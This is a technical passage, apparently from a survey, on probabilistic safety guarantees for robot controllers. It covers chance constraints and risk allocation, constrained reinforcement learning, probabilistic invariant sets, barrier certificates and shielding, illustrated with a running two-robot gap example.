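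With Gaussian noise, a CVaR limit at the 1% level requires a margin of 2.67 standard deviations, or 0.27 m. The probability of a violation is then about 0.4% per step. In this case, the CVaR limit is equivalent to a chance constraint with a smaller δ. The choice between the two matters more when the noise has heavy tails or the harm rises steeply with the size of the violation.

### Dividing a joint budget

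The exact probability that a whole plan succeeds is an integral over all its steps at once, and no general formula exists for it. Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams introduced risk allocation in 2008 to avoid computing this integral. The planner gives each constraint i its own permitted risk δᵢ and keeps the sum of these risks at or below the joint limit ε. By the union bound, the probability of any violation is then at most ε. Each δᵢ applies to a single constraint, so the Gaussian margin can enforce it.

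Splitting the allowed risk equally is simplest but rarely best. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing car whose chance of hitting a wall during the race must stay below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but gains nothing on a straight, so a good driver leaves a narrow margin at corners and a wide one elsewhere.

Suppose that during ten of the 1,000 steps the robots pass through a junction where a small margin is especially valuable. The planner could allocate 0.9 percentage points of its 1% risk budget to those ten steps and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other 990. The margin would then fall from 0.43 m to 0.31 m at the junction and rise to 0.48 m elsewhere.

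Ono and Williams's method for finding such an allocation works in rounds:

1. Divide the budget equally and compute the best plan.
2. Calculate how much of its share each constraint actually uses.
3. Take unused risk from constraints that the plan stays well clear of, and give it to those that hold the plan back.
4. Compute a new plan with the new margins, and repeat until the cost stops falling.

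The previous plan always satisfies the new margins, so the objective value can't increase from one round to the next. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) reports that, on a problem with a joint limit of 3%, the plan with equal risk shares had a true failure probability far below the limit, while the plan with reallocated risk came very close to it. *RADMPC* (2018) uses the same procedure in a decentralised planner for several vehicles.

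The procedure needs an initial plan that satisfies every individual limit. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) notes that the procedure cannot help find one, and instead moves unused risk to the constraints that the current plan violates. For plans without obstacles, Ono and colleagues can also optimise the plan and the risk shares together as a convex problem. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) observes that in other settings, optimising both together can make the problem non-convex, because the risk variables multiply the planning variables.

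The 2021 paper offers an improvement for obstacles that requires less computation. With 20 time steps and five four-sided obstacles, equal allocation divides the budget into 400 shares, one for each face at each step. The robot needs to be beyond only one face of each obstacle at a time, so the other faces need no share. The budget can then be divided into 100 shares, each four times as large.

How much the union bound overstates the risk depends on how the violations overlap. If no two can happen in the same run, the bound is exact. If all N constraints fail together or not at all, a plan that gives each constraint an equal share of ε has a true risk of only ε/N. Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are closer to the first case, since a collision at one step does not usually imply collisions at others. For the re-aiming robots, whose exits are independent, dividing a 1%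 risk limit equally gives a true risk of 0.995%. A robot that drifts slowly across a boundary and stays there for many steps is closer to the second case.

### What replanning does to the budget

Robots seldom carry out a plan to the end. Under model predictive control, they replan after every step, and each new plan usually starts with a full risk budget, which is the total probability of leaving the safe set that a plan is allowed.

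Suppose each plan covers ten steps with a joint risk of 1%, split equally among the steps. The robots execute only the first step of each plan, which carries a risk of 0.1%. After 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one exit is 63%, even though every plan met its 1% limit. If taking risks early improves the objective most, an optimised allocation might assign half of the 1% to the first step of each plan, which raises the chance of an exit to 99.3%. To keep the joint guarantee for a mission of fixed length, the planner has to subtract the risk of the steps already executed from the total allowed for the mission.

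Replanning can also leave the planner without a feasible plan. In the limited-control variant, the robots can widen the gap by at most 0.5 m per step. If a rare noise value leaves the gap at 0.9 m, they can aim for at most 1.4 m on the next step. A per-step risk of 0.001% requires aiming for 1.43 m, so the planning problem has no solution.

Wang and colleagues, whose tube-based method the previous section described, avoid this by starting each plan from the nominal state. Noise does not affect that state, so the planner can always reuse and extend the rest of the previous plan. Their limit applies to each step separately, with the risk judged from the start of the run, and does not bound the risk over the whole run.

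### Recent robot planners

Many current planners use model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates hundreds of randomly varied control sequences and averages them, giving most of the weight to those that score best on the planner's objective. MPPI can handle complicated motion and obstacles of any shape, but the averaging makes strict limits hard to enforce.

In *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds*, Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) limit the probability, at each time step, that a robot collides with any of the pedestrians around it. Their planner samples 400 paths of 20 steps each, so it has to estimate 8,000 collision probabilities in every control cycle. To make this feasible, it evaluates one set of random points per time step for all the paths together. Its estimates wrongly put the risk below the limit in fewer than 2% of cases when compared with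 exact values. Because the limit applies to each step separately, a 1% limit would allow a total risk of up to 20% over a 20-step path.

The planner practically excludes sampled paths that exceed the limit, but Trevisan and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged path may still exceed it. If half the good paths pass a pedestrian on the left and half on the right, the average goes straight through the pedestrian. They argue that the robot executes only the first step of the average, and that the tie between left and right breaks as the robot gets closer. This is a reasonable defence of the behaviour, but it doesn't bound the risk.

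Dergachev and Yakovlev (2025), *Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance With Model Predictive Path Integral*, again sets the limit per step, and separately for each pair of robots. Each robot sees its neighbours' positions with Gaussian errors and executes its own commands imprecisely. To allow for the position errors, it adds a buffer to its own radius. The buffer equals the radius of a disc around the measured position that contains the neighbour's true position with the required probability. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m in each direction, a 99% disc has a radius of 0.30 m. A margin in the direction of the neighbour alone would be 0.23 m, so using the disc adds 7 cm. The simulations involve up to about a dozen robots. With several neighbours the pairwise risks add up, and the limit does not cover their sum.

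*A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination* (Gonzales, Oh and Moore, 2025) limits the probability of a violation anywhere along the planning horizon. Its constraint function equals one if the planned trajectory violates any constraint at any step, including the minimum distance to other robots. The function's expected value is therefore the probability of a violation, and it must not exceed a chosen limit. But the robots replan as they go, and each new plan is allowed the same probability of violation again. If every sampled trajectory contains a violation, the planner relaxes the constraint and penalizes each violation instead.

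Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms*, limit risk per step and per neighbour or obstacle. They tested three versions of their planner in simulation. One uses the Gaussian margin, one uses CVaR, and a baseline reacts only to current distances. Each version ran 50 trials among 20 moving obstacles:

| Version | Robots that survived | Energy used (J) |
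|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 99.6% | 213 |
| Chance constraint | 98.1% | 168 |
| Baseline | 96.4% | 120 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between CVaR and the chance constraint to the Gaussian margin's straight-line approximation of obstacles, which the CVaR version does not need. The CVaR version also used 27% more energy, so part of its advantage may come from being more cautious overall. Survival rates varied a lot between trials, and the difference of 1.5 percentage points is only a little over two standard errors. All three versions treat safety as a penalty in the cost function, so a path that does well enough on the other terms can still exceed the risk limit. The simulated survival rates are evidence about performance but do not guarantee safety.

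### Limits on an average

Designers who train a controller often start by giving violations a large negative reward. Ono and colleagues object that this does not bound the probability of a violation, because the result depends on how the penalty compares with the other rewards. The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance, and each step earns a reward r. The constrained version adds a cost c and a limit b:

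maximise E[Σ r(x(t), u(t))] subject to E[Σ c(x(t), u(t))] ≤ b

Ono and colleagues dismiss this too, because it limits only the expected cost. That is true of costs in general, but if every unsafe step costs one unit, a limit of b = ε also keeps the risk over the horizon to at most ε, by the union bound. For the two robots, a limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per 1,000-step run gives the same 0.43 m margin as the joint chance constraint with its risk divided equally.

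In practice, researchers usually choose much looser limits. A limit of ten unsafe steps per run leads to the 0.23 m margin, and nearly every run then contains a violation. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019, has been a standard test for these methods. Their experiments allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per run of 1,000 steps, so a robot could touch a hazard 25 times in every run and still satisfy the limit. An average limit of b unsafe steps still gives some protection against very bad runs, because at most a share b/k of runs can contain k or more unsafe steps. With a limit of 25, at most a quarter of runs can contain 100 or more.

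### Putting a price on violations

Most training methods for constrained problems use a Lagrange multiplier, a price λ for each unit of cost. The controller learns to maximise its reward minus λ times its cost. After each batch of runs, the training program adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured average cost − b))

Here η is a small step size. The penalty on violations rises when the controller exceeds the limit, which discourages further violations, and falls when the controller stays below the limit, which lets it take more risk.

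Suppose the robots incur a penalty of one unit per step for each metre of margin. With a limit of ten unsafe steps per run, the penalty for each unsafe step settles at 3.75 units, and the best response is the 0.23 m margin. With a limit of 0.01, the unsafe-step penalty has to reach about 2,230 units. The trainer then sees an unsafe step about once in every hundred runs, and each one adds about five times the margin penalty for a whole run, which is about 430 units. Estimates from a few dozen runs therefore vary widely, which is one reason strict limits are hard to train.

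The penalty weight also rises only after violations have occurred, and it may keep rising after the controller has become safe enough, so training swings between unsafe and overly cautious behaviour. In 2020, Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel reduced these swings by making the weight respond to how fast the number of violations is changing as well as to the number itself. The robots can still leave the safe set during training, even if the weight is well tuned.

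### Several learning agents

Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, trains the controller more cautiously by restricting how much it may change in one update. The method can then use data from the old controller to predict the new controller's cost, and it chooses the best update whose predicted cost stays within the limit.

This no longer works if several agents update at once. Two robots might each calculate that they can safely move 20 cm closer to the other, but together they would close the gap by 40 cm. In 2021, Shangding Gu and colleagues introduced MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation), in which the agents update one after another in random order and each takes account of the earlier agents' changes. In theory, every round improves the team's reward and keeps each agent's expected costs within their limits. The implementation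 estimates these quantities from samples and simplifies the calculation, so the costs can exceed the limits during training. The same paper introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian, which penalises each cost using a Lagrange multiplier and needs less computation.

MACPO became a common baseline for later work, some of which drops the limit on average violations. Songyuan Zhang, Oswin So and colleagues require zero violations in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025). A penalty weight (Lagrange multiplier) works poorly with that requirement because the measured violation is never below zero, so the weight can rise but never fall, and the safety penalty eventually outweighs the task. Their method, Def-MARL, instead gives the team a cap on the task cost and trains the agents to minimise whichever is larger, the worst safety violation or the amount by which the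 task cost exceeds the cap. It then looks for the lowest cap at which neither is positive. Zhang, So and colleagues report more stable training, and tested the method in simulation and on small quadcopters. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) applies the same reformulation to systems in continuous time. Training towards zero violations doesn't prove that the finished controller will have none, particularly if the noise is unbounded.

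### Carrying the budget in the state

A limit on the average lets one run make up for another. To limit every run, the controller has to know how much of the budget the current run has left. State augmentation adds this amount to the state. It starts at b and falls by the cost of each step:

budget(t+1) = budget(t) − c(x(t), u(t))

Castellano and colleagues' controller, which goes left exactly Δ times, tracks a budget of this kind. Aivar Sootla and colleagues extended the approach to continuous states in *Sauté RL* (2022). Once the budget is exceeded, their method replaces the reward with a large penalty. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the controller, because the constraint is part of an ordinary reward.

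The two robots could start a run with a budget of ten unsafe steps. They can drive close together until the budget runs out, and should then retreat to the middle of the interval, where only a shift of ten standard deviations would take them outside it. Gaussian noise gives such a shift a tiny positive probability, so the robots can stay within the budget in practically every run, but not with certainty.

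A simpler addition to the state is a flag that switches from 0 to 1 at the first violation and stays there. Its expected value at the end of the run is exactly the horizon risk, so it turns a joint chance constraint into an expected cost without the conservatism of the union bound. However, unsafe steps after the first violation add no further penalty, so a controller trained with this cost may stay outside the safe set for the rest of the run. Penalizing every unsafe step gives the controller an incentive to return.

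The state can also carry the remaining risk. If the run has a permitted risk of ε(t) left and the next step takes a risk of δ, the limits for the states that follow must satisfy

δ + (1 − δ) × average of ε(t+1) ≤ ε(t)

The average covers the outcomes in which the step succeeds. The planner can allow more risk after an unlucky shift and less after a lucky one, which makes it less likely to run out of feasible plans. Replanning also no longer renews the risk budget. However, the remaining risk adds a dimension to the state, so a grid that distinguishes 100 levels of it has 100 times as many points.

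## Guarantees for the whole trajectory: probabilistic invariant sets and barrier functions

Chance-constrained planners usually guarantee safety over a whole run indirectly, by dividing a risk budget among its steps. Other methods work with the whole trajectory from the start. For small systems, a computer can calculate the highest achievable probability that the trajectory never leaves the safe set. For larger systems, it can search for a function that gives an upper bound on the probability of leaving, which is less precise but often avoids the need for a grid over the state space.

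### The highest probability of staying safe

*Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) shows how to compute the highest probability with which any controller can keep a noisy system safe for H steps. Each step gets a factor of 1 if the state is safe and 0 otherwise. The product of these factors is 1 if the whole trajectory is safe and 0 otherwise, so its average over all trajectories is the probability of staying safe.

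Let V_k(x) be the highest probability of staying safe for k more steps from state x. With no steps left, V_0 is 1 at every safe state and 0 at every unsafe one. The other values follow from the recursion

V_{k+1}(x) = max over u of E[V_k(F(x, u, d))] if x is safe, and 0 otherwise

For each control, the computer averages the values of the states the noise might lead to, and it keeps the best average. After H rounds it has V_H for every state. The best controls at each round form a controller that Abate and colleagues call maximally safe. This controller depends only on the current state and the number of steps left, so unlike the budget-tracking controllers, it doesn't need a record of past violations. A maximally safe controller always exists if the number of controls is finite. Otherwise, in rare cases, no control attains the maximum and such a controller may not exist.

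Their running example is a heating system that must keep several rooms within a temperature range but can heat only one room at a time. Its state combines continuous temperatures with a discrete mode, the room being heated. Engineers call such systems hybrid, and the same recursion works for them.

In the variant with Gaussian noise, the two robots can change the gap by at most 0.5 m per step. From a gap of 3 m, the best they can do is aim for 2.5 m, and the noise then carries the gap past the 3 m edge with a probability of 2.9 in 10 million. Starting from the edge, the risk over 1,000 steps is still about 2.9 in 10 million, because after one safe step the gap is almost always close to 2.5 m. From about there, the robots can aim for the middle of the interval, where only a shift of ten standard deviations would take the gap outside it.

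### Sets that a trajectory probably never leaves

Abate and colleagues collect all the states from which the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least 1 − ε. A trajectory that starts in this collection will probably remain in the safe set, but it may leave the collection. It can then finish the H steps in a state that is still safe but has a much higher risk, and from there the controller can't guarantee the same probability for another H steps.

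Gao and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition. They call a set an H-step probabilistic controlled invariant set if, from every state in it, some controller keeps the trajectory in the set for H steps with probability at least 1 − ε. In the infinite-horizon version, the trajectory stays in the set forever with at least this probability. (They use ε for the probability of staying, so their ε = 0.80 is a horizon risk of 20% here.) With H = 1, the definition becomes per-step safety. If ε is also 0, it becomes robust invariance, again ignoring events of probability zero.

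If a trajectory stays in the set for H steps, the guarantee applies again from the state it has reached. The probability of staying in the set for k consecutive periods of H steps is therefore at least (1 − ε)^k.

Their algorithm shrinks the safe set in repeated passes, as Bertsekas's does. Each pass discards the states from which the highest probability of staying in the current set for H steps is below 1 − ε.

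For the robots with limited control, suppose H is 1,000 and the permitted risk is 1 in 10 million. The first pass discards the gaps within 2 cm of either edge. From every remaining gap, between 1.02 and 2.98 m, the robots can stay inside the original interval with the required probability. But an invariant set must keep the trajectory within its own edges. At 2.98 m the robots can aim only for 2.48 m, and the noise exceeds the remaining 0.5 m with probability 2.9 in 10 million, so the second pass removes another 2 cm at each end. After about 20 passes nothing is left. If the permitted risk were 3 in 10 million, the first pass would discard nothing and the whole interval would qualify as an invariant set.

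The union of two probabilistic invariant sets is also a probabilistic invariant set, for the shorter of the two horizons and the larger of the two risks. Their intersection is not always one, because staying in one set may require the robots to move apart where staying in the other requires them to move closer together.

### Finite systems and continuous ones

If the system has finitely many states and controls, a linear program can replace the recursion. It finds the smallest numbers v_k(x) that are, for every control, at least as large as the average the recursion would compute, and these numbers equal V_k(x). The number of variables is the number of states times H + 1. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) uses this approach and starts from the same product of safe steps.

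The probability of staying in the safe set is harder to compute over an infinite horizon. At each safe state, the maximum probability of staying forever equals the highest expected value of that probability at the next state, over all available controls. A function that is zero everywhere also satisfies this equation, so the correct probability is the largest solution. Gao and colleagues find it with a mixed-integer program, in which binary variables select the control for each state. Solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

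For continuous states, Gao and colleagues lay a grid over both the safe set and the controls. Abate, Katoen and colleagues likewise replace the continuous system with a finite Markov chain and compute the staying probability on the chain. The error depends on how quickly the probability density of the next state changes with the present state and the control. If L is a Lipschitz constant for this density, v the volume of the safe set and r the largest cell diameter, Gao and colleagues prove that the error over H steps is at most

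4 × H × L × v × r

They add this error to the required staying probability before discarding states, so the final set satisfies the original requirement.

The bound can require an extremely fine grid. For the gap between the robots, v is 2 m and L is about 24 per square metre. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 over 1,000 steps would require nearly 400 million cells, each about 5 nanometres wide. The true error on a coarser grid is probably much smaller, because the bound adds up the worst case at every step, but a proof can use only the bound.

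Gao and colleagues ran three simulations. They report how many passes the algorithm took in two of them, but no run times.

The first simulation has two state variables and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/30 in each. With a horizon of five steps and a permitted risk of 20% over that horizon, the algorithm stopped after eight passes. The sets shrank with a longer horizon or a lower permitted risk, as the theory predicts. Gao and colleagues ignored the gridding error, arguing that L is small. But for Gaussian noise of that size, L is in the thousands, and only a grid with billions of cells would bring the error bound below one. The computed sets may well be accurate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are.

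In their second simulation, which needs no gridding, a mobile robot moves on a 4 × 4 board with obstacles and can face four directions, which gives 64 states. The robot has four actions. A command to drive forward succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the robot drifts left or right. Once it reaches a particular cell, it stays there forever. The algorithm stopped after two passes with a permitted risk of 10% over an infinite horizon.

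The third simulation regulates a room's temperature, which has to stay between 23 and 28°C for 50 minutes. The computed probability of success was above 98% from every temperature in that range, so the whole range is a 50-step invariant set with a risk of 2%. The temperature fell below the range in 1.5% of 1,000 simulated runs from 23°C, the coldest permitted start. Applying the guarantee 20 times in a row would cover 1,000 minutes, but the guaranteed probability of staying in the range would drop to 67%.

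### Every infinite-horizon set contains a robust one

The gridding error grows with the horizon H, so a grid cannot give a guarantee for an infinite horizon. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem with a theorem about what a set with an infinite-horizon guarantee must contain.

Suppose that from every state in a set, some controller can keep the trajectory inside forever with positive probability. Let θ be the highest such probability, and consider the states that attain it. At each of these states, θ is the average of the probabilities at the next state, counting states outside the set as zero. None of these probabilities exceeds θ, so their average can equal θ only if the next state also attains θ with probability one. The controller can therefore keep the trajectory among these states forever, so θ is 1 and these states form a robust controlled invariant set.

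The proof assumes that some state attains the highest probability, which may not hold. For example, a system might move from position 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/4, and so on, with a failure risk that starts at 1/4 and halves with each move. It survives for ever with a probability of about 58%, but every position carries some risk, so there is no robust set. This can't happen if the region is closed and bounded and the distribution of the next state varies continuously with the state and the control.

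The theorem leads to a two-step method. The designer first computes a robust invariant set, then adds every state from which some control leads into it at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. A trajectory that enters the robust set can stay there forever. The resulting set may not be the largest infinite-horizon set, but the method avoids the growing gridding error. But it needs a robust set to start from, and the two robots have none under Gaussian noise, so no bounded range of gaps can be an infinite-horizon set for them at any risk below 100%.

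### Barrier certificates

The recursion calculates the risk at every state. To prove that a system is safe enough, a designer needs only an upper bound on this risk, and may be able to write one as a formula.

Such a function is called a barrier certificate. It runs in the opposite direction to the safety margin h, because it is small where the system is safe and large where it is in danger. A function B is a barrier certificate if

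- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state,
- B(x) ≤ γ at every starting state,
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state, and
- E[B(F(x, u, d))] ≤ B(x) + β at every safe state, for the control u that the controller chooses there.

The last condition allows B to rise by at most β per step on average. To derive a bound on the risk, freeze each trajectory when it first becomes unsafe, so that B keeps the value it has at that moment. B starts at no more than γ, so after T steps its expected value is at most γ + βT. Every trajectory that has become unsafe contributes at least 1 to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. The share of unsafe trajectories therefore can't exceed the average:

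P(the system becomes unsafe by time T) ≤ γ + βT

If γ = 0.01, β = 0.00001 and T = 1,000, the risk is at most 0.01 + 0.01, or 2%. The first term comes from the starting state, and the second builds up over time. After 99,000 steps the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the risk.

Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas introduced certificates of this kind for stochastic systems in 2004, with β = 0. The values of B then form a supermartingale until the system becomes unsafe, and the risk stays below γ however long the system runs. Under Gaussian noise the gap between the robots eventually leaves its interval, so the robots have no useful certificate with β = 0. (A published theorem that a related barrier condition guarantees safety with probability one turned out to be false.) In 2012 Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake used a positive β to bound the risk over a finite time.

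How good the bound is depends on the choice of B. Suppose the two robots have no control limit, start at a gap of 2 m and aim for 2 m at every step. The function (g − 2)² satisfies the conditions, since it is 1 at both edges and larger outside. Its expected value at the next step is the variance of the noise, 0.01, so β is 0.01. Higher even powers of g − 2 also equal 1 at the edges, but they are much smaller near the middle:

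| B(g) | β | Bound on the risk over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| (g − 2)² | 0.01 | none (the formula gives 10) |
| (g − 2)⁴ | 0.0003 | 30% |
| (g − 2)⁶ | 0.000015 | 1.5% |
| (g − 2)⁸ | 0.00000105 | 0.1% |

The true risk is about 10⁻²⁰, so even the bound from the eighth power is very pessimistic. But verifying that bound takes one line of algebra, whereas the grid needed hundreds of millions of cells for an error of 0.1%.

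For systems with polynomial dynamics, a computer can search for the certificate. If B is a polynomial and the designer knows enough moments of the noise (the averages of its powers), the expected next value of B is a polynomial too. All the conditions then require certain polynomials to be non-negative. An optimiser can enforce this by writing each one as a sum of squares, which is never negative. A polynomial of degree six has 210 coefficients for a system with four state variables, but more than 9 million for ten robots with four variables each. That is far fewer than the 10^80 points of a grid, but still too many for the usual solvers.

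A robot may be able to estimate the distribution of its own noise but have no probabilities for what its neighbours will do, such as which way another vehicle will turn. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) is useful here because it covers systems in which the present state and the noise determine a set of possible next states. A barrier function bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps, assuming an adversary picks the worst member of this set at each step.

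### Probabilistic barrier functions

Mestres and colleagues keep the safety margin h itself and impose a condition at every safe state. In the notation used earlier for deterministic barrier functions, h is a probabilistic control barrier function if, from every safe state x, some control u satisfies

P(h(F(x, u, d)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

for a fixed α between zero and one.

The margin h is non-negative at every safe state, so (1 − α) h is too. If the next margin is at least (1 − α) h, the next state is also safe. The condition therefore keeps the per-step risk from every safe state at or below δ. The product argument for per-step safety then gives a probability of at least (1 − δ)^H of staying safe for H steps.

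The constant α affects how the robot behaves near the edge, but the guarantee would be the same with α = 1.

Checking the condition exactly requires the full noise distribution, so Mestres and colleagues derive four conditions that need less information. Let D be the amount by which the next margin exceeds (1 − α) h(x). D should be non-negative with probability at least 1 − δ.

| What the designer has | Sufficient condition |
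|---|---|
| The mean of D, and an upper limit b that D never exceeds | E[D] ≥ b(1 − δ) |
| The mean of D and its standard deviation s | E[D] ≥ s√((1 − δ)/δ) |
| Samples of the noise, and limits on D | The sample average of D is at least b(1 − δ) plus an allowance for sampling error |
| Samples of the noise only | D ≥ 0 for every sample |

The mean condition follows from Markov's inequality. The quantity b − D is never negative, and the condition keeps its mean at or below bδ, so the probability that it reaches b, where D falls to zero, is at most δ. The condition that adds the standard deviation uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a variable falls far below its mean.

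These conditions are safe but can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose the two robots aim for a gap of 2 m at the next step, whatever their current gap, and α = 1. The next margin is then 1 m minus the size of the noise, with a mean of 0.92 m and an upper limit of 1 m, so the mean condition can't certify a per-step risk below 8%. Including the margin's standard deviation of 0.06 m lowers the certified risk to 0.43%. That still guarantees only a 1.4% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, although the robots would practically never fail. The sixth-power certificate guaranteed 98.5% for the same controller because it used a higher moment of the noise. Mestres and colleagues note that higher moments can also tighten their conditions, but say that the resulting constraints on the control are usually too complicated to optimise.

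The two conditions based on samples carry a second probability, since the samples might be unrepresentative. Their guarantees have the form "with 99% confidence, the risk is at most δ". The condition on the sample average applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average of bounded variables, and then uses the mean condition. The requirement that D be non-negative for every sample comes from scenario optimisation, the sampling approach that some chance-constrained planners use. It assumes that the set of acceptable controls is convex. For a single control variable and a probability c of an unrepresentative sample, it is enough to have

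N ≥ (2/δ)(ln(1/c) + 1)

samples. With δ = 10% and c = 1%, this gives 113. For a risk of 1% over 1,000 steps, δ has to be about 0.001%. Mestres and colleagues also divide c among the steps, so an overall confidence of 99% would take about 2.5 million samples.

Their extension of this confidence from one state to a trajectory has a gap. If a controller uses the same samples at every step, the states it reaches depend on those samples, so a guarantee for each state fixed in advance does not automatically cover them. Drawing new samples at every step would avoid this problem but would need even more data.

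### A simulated corridor and a sloping ramp

Mestres and colleagues tested all four conditions on a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor 1 m wide. Gaussian noise pushed the robot sideways. At each step, an optimiser chose the control that met the condition while staying as close as possible to the robot's normal control. The permitted per-step risk was 10%, and each method controlled 400 runs of 20 steps. They also tested a fifth method, from earlier work, that bounds the risk with a martingale argument similar to the one for barrier certificates.

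| Condition | Computing time per step (ms) | Noise level at which it first had no solution |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| Sample average | 3.9 | 0.13 |
| Every sample | 80 | 0.21 |
| Martingale method | 3.5 | 0.25 |

With the new methods, the system left the corridor far less often than the guarantees allowed. This was an easy test to pass, because the guaranteed probability of staying inside was only 0.9^20, or 12%, so a controller could have failed in 88% of runs without breaking its guarantee. For the sample-based methods, even that guarantee held with only 80% confidence. The more useful result is that conditions that led to fewer violations generally stopped having a solution at lower noise levels. The martingale method tolerated the most noise, but Mestres and colleagues report that it didn't meet the required safety level.

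They then tested a real robot, a Unitree Go2, on a course 3 m long and 1 m wide, with a ramp that sloped to one side and was covered with slippery plates. The controller used the sample-average condition, with data from 5,000 steps on the same course. It kept the robot within the limits in four of five runs. The robot's normal controller and a barrier function that assumed zero disturbance both failed consistently.

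Five runs are too few to measure a failure rate, since four successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to over 99%. The slope also always pushed the robot in the same direction, so a filter that corrected only for the average push might have done well too, but the experiment did not include one. The experiment does show that the condition can be computed quickly enough for a walking robot and that measured disturbances can replace an assumed distribution.

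### Piecewise and learned certificates

A single polynomial often fits the true risk poorly, because the risk can be almost flat across most of the safe set and rise steeply near the edge. Rayan Mazouz and colleagues proposed piecewise certificates in 2024. Their simplest version divides the safe set into cells and gives B a constant value in each. The last condition for a barrier certificate then becomes a set of inequalities between these values, one or more for each cell, and linear programming can find the best values.

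This again requires partitioning the state space. A coarse partition gives a looser bound, but the bound is still valid because the inequalities must hold for the worst state in each cell.

For the limited-control robots, B needs only two values inside the safe interval, 0 for gaps between 1.5 and 2.5 m and v for the rest. From the middle cell, the robots can aim for exactly 2 m, and they land in the outer part with a probability of 5.7 in 10 million. The worst position in the outer part is at an edge of the safe interval, where the next gap is unsafe with a probability of 2.9 in 10 million and stays in the outer part about half the time. The expected next value of B from the edge is therefore 0.00000029 + v/2, which doesn't exceed v if v is 0.00000057. From the middle, the expected value of B rises by 0.00000057 × v per step, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

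With this two-valued function, the risk from an edge over 1,000 steps is at most 5.7 in 10 million, about twice the true value given by the recursion. From the middle cell, it is at most 3 in 10 billion.

Mazouz and colleagues report that piecewise constant certificates outperformed polynomials and neural networks on their test problems, and that the method scaled to systems with eight state variables. That is the number needed to describe two robots by their planar position, speed and heading. The number of cells still multiplies with each added variable unless the designer can use large cells in most directions.

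Neural networks can represent more complicated functions without a choice of cells or polynomial degree. The usual method for training one as a certificate alternates between a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner adjusts the network until it satisfies the barrier conditions at a sample of states.
2. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole region, using a grid and a Lipschitz constant to cover the states between grid points.
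3. If the conditions fail somewhere, the verifier adds those states to the sample and the learner continues.

The guarantee comes entirely from the verifier, so if the loop ends, the certificate is valid however the learner found it. But the loop may never end, even if the controller is safe.

Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues used such a loop in 2023 to certify that a system reaches a target and avoids unsafe states on the way. Their function starts at 1 or less and decreases on average until the system reaches the target. It must be at least 1/(1 − p) on unsafe states, where p is the required probability of success. By the same argument as for barrier certificates, the function can reach that value on at most a fraction 1 − p of trajectories.

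A certificate for a success probability of 99.9999% has to rise from 1 to a million. Such a steep rise gives it a large Lipschitz constant, so the verifier needs an extremely fine grid. In 2025, Thom Badings and colleagues reduced this problem by training the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate, which has to rise only from 0 to about 14. They also calculated tighter Lipschitz constants, and verified success probabilities up to 99.9999%. In the same year, Grigory Neustroev, Mirco Giacobbe and Anna Lukina extended learned certificates to continuous time, so that the guarantee also covers the moments between control steps.

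Most published examples of learned supermartingale certificates have between two and four state variables. A neural network is easy to evaluate at a single state with 40 variables, but the verifier has to cover every state with a grid, and the size of that grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does in other grid-based methods.

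## Shields: overriding a controller only when needed

A neural network can learn to control a robot well, but proving that the network is safe means checking its behaviour at every state the robot might reach. Shielding avoids that proof, because the designer has to verify only the shield. The shield checks each action before the robot carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that would break the safety guarantee.

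In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues set two requirements for a shield. Every run must satisfy the safety specification, and the shield may forbid only actions that could endanger safety. They call the second requirement minimum interference. Engineers can then write rules for a car, such as stopping at red lights, and let the controller learn to drive quickly and smoothly. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it also covers training, when the controller tries random actions.

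### Before or after the choice

A preemptive shield gives the controller a set of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the controller proposes and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Suppose noise of at most 0.6 m disturbs the two robots and their gap is 2.8 m, so the safe moves close the gap by 0.4 to 1.2 m. A preemptive shield would offer the controller this range. A post-posed shield would accept a proposal to close the gap by 0.5 m, but might replace a proposal of 0.1 m with 0.4 m, the nearest safe move.

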